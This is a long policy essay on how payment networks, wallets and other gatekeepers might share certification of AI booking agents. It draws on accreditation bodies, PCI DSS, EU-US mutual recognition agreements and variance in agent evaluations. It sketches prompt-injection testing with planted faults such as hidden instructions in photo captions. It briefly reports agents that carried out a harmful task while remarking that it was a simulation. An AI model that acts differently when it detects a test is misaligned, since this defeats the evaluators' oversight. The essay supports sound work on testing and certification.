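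The change took seven years. ILAC and IAF had intended to merge but could not get the unanimous approval they needed, according to *German Accreditation Advisory Board* by DAkkS, Germany's accreditor. The members then set up a new organisation, which Germany at first declined to join because of the legal and practical risks it saw. One dispute was over what should happen when the new body's requirements conflict with national law. A proposed amendment, described in EA's *Highlights of the 60th General Assembly* (2026), would give national law precedence. Members were due to vote on it on 18 June 2026, and DAkkS's *News Archive* shows that DAkkS has since applied for membership. Accreditors needed this long to combine two systems they already ran, so an arrangement that includes both states and card networks will need an equally clear rule about whose law takes precedence.

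An agreement between accreditation bodies does not oblige a government or a card network to accept certificates. Global ACI (2026) defines its arrangement as an agreement of this kind. According to DAkkS (2026), certificates gain recognition only when a state refers to the arrangement in law or a private scheme refers to it in a contract.

The reference is easy to add because Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) offers a model clause, which requires certificates to come from certifiers whose accreditor has signed the arrangement for the relevant standard and scope. Visa could add this clause to its rulebook now. It would still write the requirements for agents, but it would no longer choose each laboratory itself.

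### Whether the arrangement covers AI

The clause's last few words, on standard and scope, cause the difficulty for AI. The main international standard that certifiers use for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, it covers how an organisation leads, controls and improves its work with AI. A certificate would show that Wayfare's operator has sound procedures for finding and correcting errors, but not how often Wayfare books the wrong city.

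The old IAF arrangement had two degrees of recognition, set out in IAF's *Scopes*. Under a "main scope", certificates were equally reliable because the certifiers all followed the same standard for certifiers. Under a "sub-scope", they were equivalent because the certified organisations also met the same standard. Information security management, under ISO/IEC 27001, had its own sub-scope, but AI management did not.

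Under its *Approved Resolutions* (2025), Global ACI inherited the scopes that IAF and ILAC had published by 31 December 2025. It does not appear to have added AI management since. The sub-scopes it granted to EA in April 2026 covered wholesale food stores and the carbon footprint of products. So an accredited AI management certificate benefits from the general recognition of management-system certifiers, but apparently not from the more specific recognition that information security certificates have.

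Some regions have moved faster. APAC (2025) already listed ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. In November 2025, EA (2025) made ISO/IEC 42006 mandatory for accrediting such certifiers in Europe. The American accreditor ANAB has an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, described in ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001*, but ANAB's *International Recognition* does not list the standard among the accreditor's recognised scopes, either worldwide or in the Asia-Pacific region.

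In March 2026 the certifier BSI announced that it was the first to hold American, British and Dutch accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2026). It seems to have found that one accreditation was not enough. Customers may simply prefer a familiar name on the certificate, but a certifier would have less reason to get all three if buyers everywhere treated them as equivalent.

Even full recognition would leave a gap, because ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. IAF (2025) reports advice from a pilot programme that riskier uses need an additional scheme with testable criteria and rules on sampling, as in forestry and food safety. Private companies can own such schemes. Global ACI's *Documents* lists agreements signed in 2026 with the owners of several schemes, including the food safety schemes BRCGS, IFS and FSSC. An owner has to join Global ACI as a stakeholder member, have its scheme evaluated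 and appoint a contact who can respond within seven days.

A payment network, or the company behind AIUC-1, could use this route for a certification scheme for booking agents. Accreditors in many countries could then check certifiers against the scheme. The food industry's experience shows that this does not require a treaty or even a government standard, but the gatekeepers would still have to accept the certificates.

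### How card networks combined their security rules

Card networks have already dealt with a similar problem. In the early 2000s Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had their own security programme for the shops and companies that handle card numbers, such as Visa's Cardholder Information Security Program and Mastercard's Site Data Protection. A shop that accepted all five brands could have to meet five sets of requirements for the same server.

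In December 2004 the networks agreed on a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. Two years later they founded a council that writes the requirements and qualifies the outside assessors. A shop that needs an assessment can use the same report with all five networks.

The networks gave up their separate requirements and lists of assessors, but each kept its powers of enforcement and still decides who may handle its cards. Each network decides which businesses need an outside assessor and which may fill in a questionnaire, and it can penalise businesses that fall short, usually through their banks.

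PCI DSS shows that Ant, Mastercard and Visa can share certification requirements, as they plan to, while each makes its own decisions. The standard already covers part of Wayfare, whose operator must comply if it stores or transmits Ana's card number. The networks could extend the same model to prompt injection and the protection of an agent's signing keys.

Extending this arrangement to behaviour would be harder. A stolen card number threatens all five networks in much the same way, so they had little reason to disagree about what to prevent. If Wayfare picks a hotel for its commission, the card network loses nothing, though Ana may be annoyed and a regulator may be interested. Ant also did not help found the council, and would probably want a say in the requirements before accepting them for wallets.

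### Fifteen agreements or one

If every pair of six gatekeepers signed a separate recognition agreement, they would need 15 agreements. In general, *n* gatekeepers need *n(n − 1)/2*. If the six set up one shared arrangement instead, they would need only six accessions, one each.

The comparison depends on how much the common arrangement costs to set up. Suppose a bilateral agreement costs $200,000 to negotiate, and a common arrangement costs $1 million to design plus $100,000 for each member to join.

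| Gatekeepers | Bilateral agreements | Cost of bilateral agreements | Cost of one arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | $0.6 million | $1.3 million |
| 4 | 6 | $1.2 million | $1.4 million |
| 5 | 10 | $2.0 million | $1.5 million |
| 6 | 15 | $3.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 10 | 45 | $9.0 million | $2.0 million |

On these figures, three networks would do better with separate agreements, and five or more gatekeepers with one arrangement. A seventh gatekeeper would need six new bilateral agreements, costing $1.2 million in total, or could join the single arrangement for $100,000.

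Bilateral agreements also leave gaps, because each covers only the two parties that signed it. If Visa accepts Mastercard's tests and Mastercard accepts Ant's, Visa still has not agreed to accept Ant's. Unless the agreements rule it out, an operator might try to use Ant's approval to get Mastercard's, and then use Mastercard's to get into Visa's system. In a shared arrangement, every member knows from the start whose results it is accepting.

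On the other hand, a common arrangement depends on careful admissions, because once it admits a poor certifier, every member accepts that certifier's certificates. Two gatekeepers with similar needs can also agree on more than all six can. Some of the 15 pairs would gain little from an agreement. The marketplace and a state's travel-licensing office, for example, have little to recognise beyond company documents.

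Joining only for particular fields, as the accreditors do, deals with much of this. Iceland's accreditor can have its inspection work recognised without being good at calibration. Wayfare's six gatekeepers could likewise all join one arrangement for company records, while only the two card networks and the wallet joined it for security tests. They would share one secretariat and one complaints procedure, and none would have to accept a test outside its chosen fields.

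### Recognise now, standardise first or keep checking

People who want broad recognition would have gatekeepers accept each other's approvals now, even where their requirements differ. Europe's history supports their case. Before the Cassis judgment, removing a trade barrier usually meant negotiating a common rule that every member government had to approve. The judgment opened markets without requiring a common definition of liqueur. AI agents change so quickly that a common standard started today could be out of date by the time it is published. Small operators would have to keep paying for six checks while it was being drafted, whereas the large companies on the drafting committee could afford to wait.

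The case for agreeing on a common standard first is that approvals are hard to trust when they mean different things. In the example, a wallet that accepts the network's pass lets in an agent that the wallet's own rule would exclude. With a single rule, the operator knows what to build before spending anything and has nothing to gain from looking for an easier test. This order has also worked before. The card networks agreed on PCI DSS before sharing assessments, and governments agreed on maritime safety requirements long before the EU and the United States recognised each other's approvals. Common rules also remove differences in requirements, which usually cost more than duplicate tests.

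Gatekeepers that want to keep their own checks can reply that they will bear the loss if somebody else's test was poor. If all six rely on one laboratory, a flaw it misses gets into six systems at once. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a booking agent, and trying six methods is more likely to reveal it than settling on one too early. Gatekeepers can also share evidence and still decide separately. Browser makers, for instance, each decide which issuers of website certificates to trust, though they draw on many of the same audits.

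Which of these positions is right depends on what a gatekeeper wants to know about Wayfare. Separate checks are hard to defend for the operator's identity, because six people would look up the same company in the same register. They are easier to defend for behaviour, as long as the tests differ. Security is an intermediate case. The network and the wallet disagree about how many attacks to try, but both want Wayfare to ignore hidden instructions, so they could agree on a common standard. Recognising each other's security rules as they stand would get Wayfare into the wallet sooner, but the wallet would have to accept a weakness that it has good reason to refuse.

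| Claim about the agent | Suitable form | What the gatekeeper gives up | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: who operates Wayfare | Accept named registers and checkers, unilaterally at first, then through one arrangement open to all six | Its own identity check | The facts are the same for everyone, and a state can supply a company record without relying on Visa's checks in return |
| Mandate: what Ana allowed | Common format, with each recipient verifying every mandate; accept one shared test that Wayfare's software handles the format correctly | Its own message format | Ana gives a new mandate for each trip, so there is no earlier result to recognise |
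| Security: whether outsiders can hijack Wayfare | Common standard and shared assessors, as in PCI DSS; until then, an ordinary agreement under which one laboratory tests to each side's rules | Its separate requirements, but not its power to refuse or penalise | Gatekeepers want to prevent much the same attacks, and a single good laboratory can serve them all |
| Behaviour: whether Wayfare books properly when nobody attacks it | Share full test reports, with each gatekeeper setting its own limits and adding tests where needed | Some secrecy about its methods | Gatekeepers care about different errors, test results are uncertain, and no common standard for booking agents exists yet |

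## Building confidence between gatekeepers: the EU-US experience

Since 1998 the EU and the United States have been trying to build enough trust between their regulators for each side to rely on the other's tests and inspections. Their first attempt to do this for inspections of medicine factories failed and their second succeeded, so we can ask what they did differently the second time.

### The 1998 agreement

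The heads of large European and American companies lobbied for the agreement, and Correia de Brito and colleagues mention estimates that it would save more than $1.5 billion. After four years of talks, the two sides signed the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States*. It has a general part and six annexes, which cover telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device disturbs other electronics), electrical safety, recreational boats, inspections of medicine factories, and medical devices. For most products it was an ordinary agreement like those described in the previous section.

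If a laboratory in Ohio wanted to test telephones for the European market, an American authority first had to check that it met the EU's requirements for certifiers, designate it, and propose it to the EU. The EU had 60 days to accept or oppose the proposal. To oppose it, the EU needed documented evidence that the laboratory was incompetent or broke the requirements, and it could take another 30 days to examine that evidence. If the EU objected, the laboratory stayed off the list. A joint committee could then have the laboratory verified, after which the Americans could propose it again.

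If the EU doubted a listed laboratory, it had to explain why in writing and let the laboratory reply. A committee for the sector had ten days to settle the matter, and a committee for the whole agreement had ten more. If neither could agree, the EU could have the laboratory suspended. Permanent withdrawal was harder, because the laboratory had at least 30 days to defend itself and stayed on the list if the American side supported it. Certificates issued before a suspension or withdrawal generally remained valid, unless a regulator objected on grounds such as health or safety.

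These rules let a side that doubted a laboratory stop relying on it within about three weeks. They also gave that side a lot of power, because the suspension lasted until both sides agreed on the laboratory's future.

Most of the annexes began with a transition period for the two sides to get to know each other's systems. It lasted 18 months for boats, 24 months for telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility, and three years for medicines and medical devices. In telecoms, regulators practised on real applications. They had to evaluate test reports from the other side's laboratories, tell applicants exactly what was missing, and decide within six weeks. For medical devices, the two sides planned seminars, joint training and observed inspections. In the final six months, they would decide together which certifiers had submitted enough adequate reports.

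### Which annexes worked

The annexes on telecoms and electromagnetic compatibility went into operation on 14 December 2000. By June 2001, according to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the United States had designated 23 certifiers for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. Telecoms manufacturers increasingly worked to international standards, so the two sides had less to disagree about. Recognition was also easier because the EU had relaxed its telecoms law in 1998 to let manufacturers declare their own equipment compliant, which made American certifiers less important for getting into Europe.

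The annex on electrical safety went badly. The EU already let manufacturers declare ordinary appliances safe, while the American workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), required approval from a laboratory it recognised. European exporters therefore stood to gain the most from the annex, under which OSHA was to rely on European authorities to visit and review European laboratories.

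OSHA believed those authorities had not properly reviewed the applications it received from 15 EU countries, which were largely in languages other than English. It rejected several because they were incomplete or because of the language, insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, and in October 2000 began asking for a fee. The text of the annex favoured the EU, since it plainly committed OSHA to relying on the European visits. But OSHA would have had to answer for unsafe equipment in American workplaces, and the annex did not fix the problems with the applications.

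The quarrel also threatened recognition for telecoms, because the telecoms annex allowed full recognition to begin only after a representative number of certifiers had been accepted for electrical safety. Recognition went ahead for telecoms anyway, but never for electrical safety. Correia de Brito and colleagues write that neither side suspended the electrical annex, but the EU suspended it in January 2003. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) cites OSHA's refusal to rely on European assessments as one reason.

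The disagreement continued after the annex ended, when the European Commission asked the United States to accept manufacturers' own declarations for some electrical products. OSHA (2010) refused because such a system would not give workers the high degree of protection that American law requires. It added that it was not calling the European system deficient for the EU's own purposes.

Under the medical device annex, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was to accept reports from European certifiers. The two sides extended the transition period by two years, never completed the planned exercises, and let the annex lapse in 2003. An FDA official complained that the agency had received too little money for the extra work. The annex had required the two sides to finish the exercises quickly, but only as far as their resources allowed.

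The annex on boats started well but later fell out of use. American exporters mostly kept using the European certifiers they already knew, through subcontracts with American ones. Because the annex covered only safety, it stopped operating in 2006 after the EU added requirements on noise and emissions.

According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, the two annexes still in operation in 2016 covered about a fifth of the trade that the agreement was expected to cover. Pelkmans and de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, had reached a similar figure, but both also worked on the 2016 paper, so this is not independent confirmation. They observe that the EU had brought three sectors where its companies were competitive into the talks to balance the deal, and that the problems accumulated in those sectors.

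### The second attempt at medicines

The 1998 annex on medicines was meant to let each side rely on the other's factory inspections. European inspectors would not need to visit a New Jersey factory that the FDA had already inspected, and the FDA would not need to visit a Milan factory that European inspectors had already inspected. But the FDA concluded that it had to examine each EU country's laws, structures and practices separately, and the two sides did not finish the work in three years. Correia de Brito and colleagues count the annex among the failures.

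The FDA nevertheless had its own reason to want recognition. Pink Sheet's *FDA Mutual Reliance With EU On Inspections Is Slow Going* reports that more than 40% of the agency's inspections were still in Europe, although the FDA acknowledged that it needed to spend the money elsewhere.

In 2017 the two sides replaced the annex. The Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) sets out seven criteria for judging an inspectorate. It must have the legal power to inspect, manage conflicts of interest, assess and reduce risks, oversee the factories in its territory, have enough resources and use them, employ trained inspectors, and be able to protect the public from poor-quality medicines. An inspectorate does not have to follow the same procedures as the one judging it.

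Each European inspectorate had to send the FDA a file with prescribed contents:

- the report of an audit of the inspectorate that the FDA had been invited to observe, with at least three months' notice
- a signed questionnaire on conflicts of interest
- four inspection reports, including one from the inspection watched during the audit
- its procedures for finalising reports and for training inspectors, with the training records of the inspectors who wrote those four reports
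- a list of the factories it was responsible for

The FDA arranged the translation into English, which removed one of the issues OSHA and the EU had quarrelled over. It had 70 days to decide after receiving the translated file. It assigned two teams so it could assess two inspectorates at a time. The EU had to assess only one American agency and confirmed the FDA's equivalence in June 2017.

This time, missing the deadlines had consequences. Recognition could begin on 1 November 2017 only if the FDA had assessed at least eight inspectorates. The annex would end if the FDA had not assessed all of them by 15 July 2019, though each file an inspectorate sent late extended that deadline by 90 days. Importers in the EU also had to keep retesting batches of American medicines until the FDA had recognised every member state's inspectorate, so a delay by the FDA would cost American manufacturers money.

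The table compares the timetable with the dates in the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). It adds the United Kingdom, which was still an EU member at the time.

| FDA's deadline | Assessments due | Countries recognised since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom |
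| 1 March 2018 | 4 | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania |
| 1 June 2018 | 2 | Ireland, Lithuania |
| 1 December 2018 | 6 | Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Portugal |
| 15 July 2019 | 8 | Bulgaria, Cyprus, Germany, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia |

The FDA met every deadline, three of them on the last possible day. In late June 2019, Slovakia was the only country it had yet to recognise (Mezher, 2019, *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact*). The FDA recognised Slovakia on 11 July, four days before the annex would have ended.

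### What the regulators accept and what they keep

Accepting an inspection document under the new annex means relying on the facts in it. The FDA can therefore accept an Italian inspector's finding that a filling line was dirty and decide for itself what to do. Either side may also reject a particular document, for instance because it contains serious inconsistencies, but must give reasons.

Both sides kept the right to inspect factories in each other's territory at any time, but they agreed to treat such inspections as an exception, to give written notice, and to let the local inspectors join. Either side can suspend its recognition of an inspectorate without the other's consent, but it must explain its decision. Each recognised European inspectorate must undergo an audit every five to six years, and the FDA may observe the audit.

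Exchanging full inspection reports required a separate arrangement, because they contain trade secrets. The FDA, the European Commission and EMA signed one in August 2017, according to EMA's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*.

The pandemic made the arrangement more valuable. The FDA paused most inspections in March 2020 and carried out only three abroad in the rest of that fiscal year. GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the FDA turned to alternatives such as the reports of trusted foreign regulators, which it had not used extensively before. According to HSToday's account of an earlier GAO report, an inspection by certain European regulators could replace an FDA inspection. Most of the other alternatives, such as asking a manufacturer for its records, could supply useful information but not replace an inspection.

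The two sides have since widened the arrangement. They added veterinary medicines on 30 May 2023, when the FDA recognised 16 countries' inspectorates for these products, and the FDA completed the remaining assessments on 29 May 2026. Since 1 October 2025, after eight years of relying on FDA inspections in the United States, EU authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in other countries, such as a visit to a factory in India. Each authority decides whether to do so case by case, according to the risk, and may then postpone its own inspection (EMA, 2025). *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025) reports that the EU's inspectors first tested this in a pilot, which was already under way in 2023.

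### What made the difference

Giving the regulator the final say probably prevented another quarrel like the one over electrical safety, where trade negotiators had promised that OSHA would rely on people it did not trust. The European Commission drew a similar lesson in 2004, when it concluded that a political agreement cannot guarantee implementation by an independent agency. But regulators' control does not fully explain the 2017 decision, which trade officials still signed. The FDA could already block recognition under the 1998 medicines annex, because it co-chaired the committee that had to agree unanimously on which inspectorates were equivalent, and for years it recognised none. It also had to want recognition, and by 2017 it needed its inspectors elsewhere.

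The 1998 annex already provided for assessing each inspectorate separately and listing those that passed. The work was better organised under the new annex, with a fixed file, a fixed time and two teams. Recognition also no longer had to wait until the end of a three-year transition period. It started with the first eight countries and grew as others passed, so a slow inspectorate in one country did not delay recognition of a good one in another.

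The dates best support the use of deadlines with consequences. The FDA met all five deadlines for human medicines, and the clause that would have ended the annex in 2019 covered only the inspectorates for those medicines. The committee was also supposed to consider adding human vaccines by July 2022, but missing that date had no consequence. It postponed the decision because of the pandemic, and EMA's overview gives no new date. Veterinary medicines also fell behind. GMP Publishing reports that the European Commission and the FDA extended the deadline for those assessments to 31 January 2025, and the FDA finished almost 16 months after that.

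However, the FDA did finish the veterinary assessments, so the threat of termination probably sped up the work but wasn't necessary for it. Such a threat also doesn't work on a party that doesn't want the agreement. OSHA, for example, would have been unlikely to work faster to save the electrical annex.

In 2017 the EU and the US could deal with medicines alone, which helped more than the narrow scope of the annex they agreed. In 1998 they had traded one sector against another, so trouble over electrical safety could spread to telephones. The 2017 annex covers only factory inspections and leaves out human blood and tissues, but the 1998 medicines annex was nearly as narrow, and the boats annex lapsed even though it was narrow too.

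The regulators had also had 19 years to get to know each other, and EMA says that the 2017 annex benefited from earlier pilot projects on inspections. But a long acquaintance was not essential, since Canada evaluated the inspectorates of 15 EU countries in a shorter transition period than the Americans had, and its recognition arrangement with the EU has operated since February 2003. With only one success on the American side, nobody can say how much each factor contributed, but a willing regulator and a precise work plan look more important than the wording of the treaty.

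### A procedure for two payment networks

Suppose Wayfare's two card networks want an ordinary agreement covering tests of whether hidden text can hijack an agent. Each network's testers would apply the other's rule. The medicines annex suggests how the networks could build up to this. The numbers and periods below are assumed.

1. **Exchange files, in the first two months.** Each network sends the other its test method, four recent reports, its testers' training records and its rules for keeping sales staff out of the results. At least one report should be about an agent that failed. The security staff who will have to rely on the tests judge the file, and they list anything missing within 30 days.
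2. **Assess together, in months three and four.** Each team watches the other carry out a complete test. Both teams then separately test the same ten agents, some of which have weaknesses that a third person has planted. Without these, two careless teams could pass all ten and appear to agree perfectly.
3. **Run a trial, in months five to ten.** Each network evaluates the other's reports on real applications but still does its own test. It records every agent that the other team passed and its own team failed. As in the telecoms annex, it tells applicants exactly what is missing and decides within six weeks.
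4. **List the testers.** Each network decides whether to recognise the other's team, for this one kind of test and for named types of agent. If it refuses, it says what the team must correct, and a second assessment covers only those points.
5. **Review the listing every year.** The networks repeat the observed test and each retests a random one in twenty of the agents it has accepted from the other. Either can test any agent itself or suspend the other's team at once, with written reasons. Earlier passes stand unless there is a security reason to reopen them.

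The trial needs enough agents to give a meaningful result. If the first network retests 60 agents that the second has passed and would have passed them all itself, it can be 95% confident only that it would fail fewer than about 5% of the agents the second network passes. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 300 retests without a disagreement, as with Wayfare's test bookings. Few networks will have 300 new agents in six months, so they may have to accept the weaker result and rely on the yearly retests to improve it.

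Operators save nothing during the trial because they still take both tests, but the networks could make up for this by charging only one fee. To give themselves a reason to finish, the networks could agree that neither's tests will count at the other until both have completed their assessments, and that the arrangement will end after a year if they have not. A network that delayed would then also delay acceptance of its own tests at the other network. This incentive works only if both networks want their tests accepted.

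### Where the comparison is weak

A medicine factory's buildings, machines and staff change little in the year after an inspection, so a sound report stays useful for some time. But Wayfare's operator may replace the agent's model several times a year. The procedure still works partly because it assesses the testers, whose skills last longer than any one version of an agent. Those skills also go out of date, though. A team that was good at last year's attacks may know nothing about this year's, so an audit every five or six years would be far too rare.

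Competition is a more serious difficulty. The FDA loses no customers when a European inspectorate does well, whereas two card networks compete for the same operators, shops and cardholders. A network could use the file exchange to learn which agents its rival is about to admit, or find fault with good tests to keep the rival's operators waiting. Regulators have legal duties and, in this case, a treaty between their governments, but the networks would have only a contract. Competition authorities might also object to rivals sharing information about applicants. The networks could reduce these risks by having an outside body hold the files, plant the weaknesses and count the disagreements, though they would have to agree on a body they both trusted.

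The networks may also lack the FDA's motive. The FDA had factories to inspect all over the world and too few inspectors to keep visiting Europe. A network with 30 applicants a year can test them all itself, so its security staff will have little reason to spend ten months studying a rival's methods. They are more likely to do so when agents arrive faster than they can test them.

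## Testing and supervising the certifiers

A payment network with more agents than it can test will have to rely on verdicts from a rival's testers or an outside certifier. This is fairly safe for facts such as the operator's identity, but less so for security and behaviour, where two competent and honest certifiers can test the same agent and reach opposite verdicts.

### Two certifiers and one pass mark

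Suppose a certifier tests Wayfare on 100 difficult bookings, with traps such as hidden instructions and places that share a name, and passes it if it handles at least 90 safely. The certifier draws the bookings at random from a very large collection, of which Wayfare would handle exactly 90% safely. (All these figures are assumed.) Wayfare may score 87 one week and 93 the next, depending on which bookings it gets, and it will pass about 58% of the time.

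A second certifier that draws its own 100 cases has the same 58% chance of passing Wayfare. The probability that one certifier passes it and the other fails it is 2 × 0.58 × 0.42, or about 49%, even though neither has made a mistake. An operator that could apply to both and show only the better result would pass 83% of the time.

Using more cases helps with most agents, but not with this one.

| Share of all cases the agent handles safely | Chance of passing a 100-case test | Chance that two certifiers disagree, 100 cases each | Chance that they disagree, 1,000 cases each |
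|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 23% | 36% | Under 1% |
| 90% | 58% | 49% | 50% |
| 93% | 91% | 17% | Under 0.1% |
| 95% | 99% | 2% | Practically zero |

With 1,000 cases, luck typically moves the score by only about one point, so the certifiers almost always agree about an agent that is three points above or below the pass mark. They still often disagree about an agent exactly on the mark, however many cases they use.

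A gatekeeper can also leave a margin by raising the pass mark. If it raises the mark to 95 out of 100, an agent that handles 87% of cases safely passes less than 1% of the time, down from 23%. But an agent that handles 95% safely now passes only 62% of the time, so the margin suits a gatekeeper that would rather turn away a good agent than admit a bad one.

Another kind of margin lets the certifier pass an agent that scores 95 or more, fail one that scores 84 or less, and report anything in between as undecided. Two certifiers would then contradict each other about Wayfare less than once in 200 tries, but about nine tests in ten would end without a verdict. A simpler approach is for the certifier to report the score and the number of cases and let each gatekeeper choose its own margin.

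### The same agent with a different score

These calculations assume that the certifiers differ only in the cases they draw, but an agent's score also changes when a tester repeats the same cases. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran several programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Differences remained even with the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words turned off.

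They also found that scores depend heavily on how success is defined. One agent solved 34% of the tasks on an average attempt, 53% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. Ana pays for Wayfare's first attempt, so a certificate based on the best of five would be of little use to her.

An agent's overall score can stay steady while its results on individual tests vary. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding agent five times under identical conditions, and the agent's overall score hardly changed. But on 16 of the 32 test points, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. Two certifiers could therefore give Wayfare the same score but warn the gatekeeper about different bookings.

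An agent's set-up can affect its test score more than chance does. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a model that scored 45.9% on a programming test with one scaffold and 55.4% with another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold changed one model's score by 4 tasks out of 15 in a test of customer service for a shop.

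This is less of a problem for certifiers than it sounds, because gatekeepers admit complete agents. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently tests rank agents and the models inside them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of complete agents scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. A certifier should therefore test the version of Wayfare that customers use, not a copy it has built around the same model.

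But a reliable ranking does not guarantee a reliable score. Two certifiers could rank ten agents in the same order even if the first scored every agent five points higher than the second. With a pass mark of 90, an agent that scored 92 with the first certifier would score 87 with the second and fail.

### What government institutes found by testing together

Several governments have set up institutes to test AI, and ten of them belong to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) studied each institute's role in those three and found no later exercise.

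The first, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, took place in autumn 2024 and tested a model, not an agent. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore scored it at 89.9%, Britain at 94.8% and the United States at 96.4%. The three compared their code and records and traced the gap to how their software picked the answer out of the model's text and how much text they let the model write. After correcting this, Singapore got 96.2%. If the pass mark had been 90%, Singapore would at first have failed the model because of its own software.

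On a reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain to 82.7 in the United States, mainly because the Americans wrote their instructions to the model carefully, while the British used basic ones. Both scores are correct for the instructions used. Wayfare's operator writes its instructions, so the certifier should not change them.

The second exercise, in February 2025, covered languages and cybersecurity. The third, published in July 2025, was the first to concentrate on agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. In one half, two agents each faced 156 tasks involving fraud or the leaking of private information, in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests and the other institutes marked the results in their own languages, so the exercise could not show whether separate testers would agree.

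Marking the tests was hard. When the institutes compared human markers with AI models acting as judges, the two disagreed on between 15% and 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient. Human markers also disagreed with one another, because it was not always clear, for example, whether an agent could send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

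In the other half, the British, Australian and EU institutes gave two agents hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect overall. More randomness worsened one agent's results. Trying each puzzle several times made the results steadier, but the benefit levelled off after about five attempts.

Faults in the tests caused more trouble. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which alone made four out of ten attempts fail. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in 13% of one agent's failures and 40% of the other's, although a better agent might have worked around many of them. A certifier should therefore review the failed attempts before reporting a score, and the operator should be able to see them.

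The best evidence on whether separate testers agree comes from South Korea and Singapore. Their institutes each built their own testing software and ran the same 11 office, customer-service and personal tasks on the same three models, ten times each. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the results, counting a run as fully safe if the agent met every applicable safety criterion.

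| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Safety criteria met, Singapore | Safety criteria met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% | 84% | 79% |
| B | 36% | 14% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 14% | 3% | 64% | 60% |

The institutes ranked the models in the same order. But if a gatekeeper required half of all runs to be fully safe, Model A would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea. With about 110 runs on each side, the 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the institutes attribute it to their set-ups and scaffolds. For example, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) explains that Korea's agents had to call a simulated user to ask a question, while Singapore's software alternated between the agent and the user.

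The gap is much smaller in the last two columns, because a single slip stops a run from counting as fully safe but fails only one criterion. Those columns reveal less about an agent that fails early, since it can't overspend if it never reaches the payment page. In Korea, Model C failed so early in its tasks that 82% of the safety criteria were never tested, compared with 26% in Singapore. A certifier should therefore report how often the agent reached the risky step.

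The network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to make results comparable, and the members plan to give agents particular attention next. Until they do, gatekeepers that want comparable results will have to specify details such as the agent version, time limit, number of attempts and marking rules in their own requirements.

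### Giving every certifier the same agent

Laboratories that test water, food or blood have long had to show through proficiency testing that they get the same results. For instance, an organiser prepares a batch of water with a known amount of lead and sends a bottle to every laboratory. Each one measures the lead by its usual method without knowing the answer. The organiser then subtracts the accepted value from each result and divides the difference by a tolerable spread to get a score. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, while a score below −3 or above 3 means that the laboratory has to find out what went wrong.

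In the Wayfare example, the accepted value would be 90 and the tolerable spread could be three points, which is roughly what chance produces with 100 cases. A certifier that reported 94 would get a score of 1.3, which is acceptable. One that reported 78 would get −4 and would need to explain its result.

The Korean and Singaporean institutes ran something close to a proficiency test, but nobody knew the right answer, so their results don't show which institute was more accurate. An organiser can avoid this problem by planting faults, as in the procedure for two payment networks in the previous section.

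Agents are more awkward samples than bottles from one batch, so a proficiency test for them could separate the causes of disagreement by working in three rounds:

1. Every certifier marks the same 200 recorded bookings. The recordings do not change, so any disagreement comes from the marking.
2. Every certifier runs the same cases on the same frozen version of an agent. Differences beyond those in the first round come from luck or from how the certifiers run their tests.
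3. Every certifier chooses its own cases, as it would in its normal work, and tests ten versions of the agent. The organiser has planted a fault in six of them, such as obeying instructions hidden in photo captions. The other four have no planted fault, which exposes a certifier that catches every fault by failing everything.

Certifiers may take unusual care when they know an organiser is watching, so it would help to submit some of the ten as ordinary applications. The organiser should not sell certificates itself. It also needs new faults for every test, because last year's will soon be widely known. Agents may also act differently when they detect a test. Seah and colleagues recorded a few that carried out a harmful task while remarking that it was a simulation.

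### Who chooses and pays the certifier

A proficiency test can show that a certifier is able to find faults, but not that it will report them when the agent belongs to a paying customer.

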